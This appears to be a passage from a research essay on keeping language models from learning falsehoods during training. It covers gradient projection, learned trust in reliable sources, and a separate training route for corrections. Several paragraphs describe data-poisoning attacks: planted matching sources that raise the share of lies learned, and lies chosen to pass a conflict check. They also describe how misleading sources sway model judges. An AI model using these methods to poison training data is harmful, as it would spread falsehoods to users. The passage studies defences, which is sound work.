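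Judges can also trust a source too much. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a misleading source 1.3% of the time when the prompt described it as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models shifted towards a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was 0% reliable. These experiments used multiple-choice questions, but an attacker who writes both a claim and its supposed source could exploit the same weakness.

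The evidence route accepts a held-back claim whenever a trusted source matches it, which avoids the judge's tendency to reject true updates. When the sources were genuine, it admitted no lies, as the design guaranteed. When an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the share of those lies the model learned rose from 8% to 29%. Lies per 1,000 training claims rose from 23 to 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone. When 30% of the sourced updates came with an outdated source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

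Projection could still help a judge by flagging posts for review. Conflict-only projection already computes whether a post opposes the trusted facts, so a program could send such posts to a person instead of silently removing part of their gradients. Clemente and colleagues detected conflict with a simple classifier that used a pretrained GPT-2's activations and gradients. It sorted facts into familiar, new and conflicting with 94.7% accuracy, but it didn't sort the conflicting claims into true and false. Metales and Grabenheinrich also found that an attacker with access to the model could choose lies that pass a conflict check.

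### Learning which sources are reliable

A model may also learn by itself to give more weight to reliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and questions about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did.

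They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about those aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although the second round of training didn't reward treating the tags differently. Research on negation neglect found that explicit warnings that a document is false do little, but here the model had learned from earlier training how reliable each tag was.

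The gradients may explain this. Before the second round, the gradient of a new definition was already more closely aligned with the gradients of its questions if the definition had the reliable tag. Projection depends on this kind of alignment. If the same thing happens with real text, a claim written like a forum post would change the model's answers less than the same claim written like an encyclopedia entry, and a correction from a reliable source would change them more.

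The effect was small, the data was artificial, and the cause is uncertain. On one direct test, definitions with a completely unfamiliar tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also warn that a model could learn to treat falsehoods as reliable if they appear consistent, as popular conspiracy theories do. Members of a weightlifting forum are usually right about slang and training logs, so a model could learn to treat their claims about physiology as reliable too, even false ones.

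### A separate route for corrections

Supporters of projection can reply that the model doesn't have to learn corrections from unreliable text. The developer can train on forum posts with projection, and on textbooks and official records without it. The model would then learn the new deadlift record from the competition's published results. It wouldn't learn a correction that appears only on the forum until a more reliable source included it, but this matters little if the developer wanted the forum only for its style.

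The closest test of this reply is Metales and Grabenheinrich's evidence route. The share of updates that the model learned rose from 24% to 62% when half of the claims had sources, and to 98% when all did. The route checked individual claims rather than whole documents, and the sources were perfect. The developer still has to decide which texts to trust, but choosing a few reliable publications is much easier than checking every post.

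The way the developer trains on corrections also matters. *Knowingly Wrong* fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false versions of 12 facts drawn from current events. The more strongly the model still represented the true version as true, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. The model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its stored facts from a falsehood, so a correction that it repeats without accepting might cause similar harm. Partly blocking a correction with projection could produce that state, which favours leaving the constraint off entirely for reliable text. For 11 of the 12 facts, presenting the false version as part of a coherent story caused less misalignment than instructing the model to assert it, so corrections may also work better when the training text includes their context and consequences.

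A developer who trains corrections without projection can also limit the damage to other facts by varying the wording of the training examples. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model answered 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts by repeating a single statement, and 44 to 48% when they used varied examples.

Reliable text also has to address an error to correct it. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that left out the countries with false capitals, answers giving a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Their guessing game showed that even text that addresses the error may not repair all the damage.

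The two routes also have to stay consistent. After the model learns the new record, the developer must remove the old one from the trusted set and recompute the reference. If the reference measures drift from a frozen copy of the model, the developer must also replace that copy. Otherwise, the program would treat the correction as damage, and a method such as SafeGrad, which adds the trusted gradient to every update, would push the model back towards the old record.
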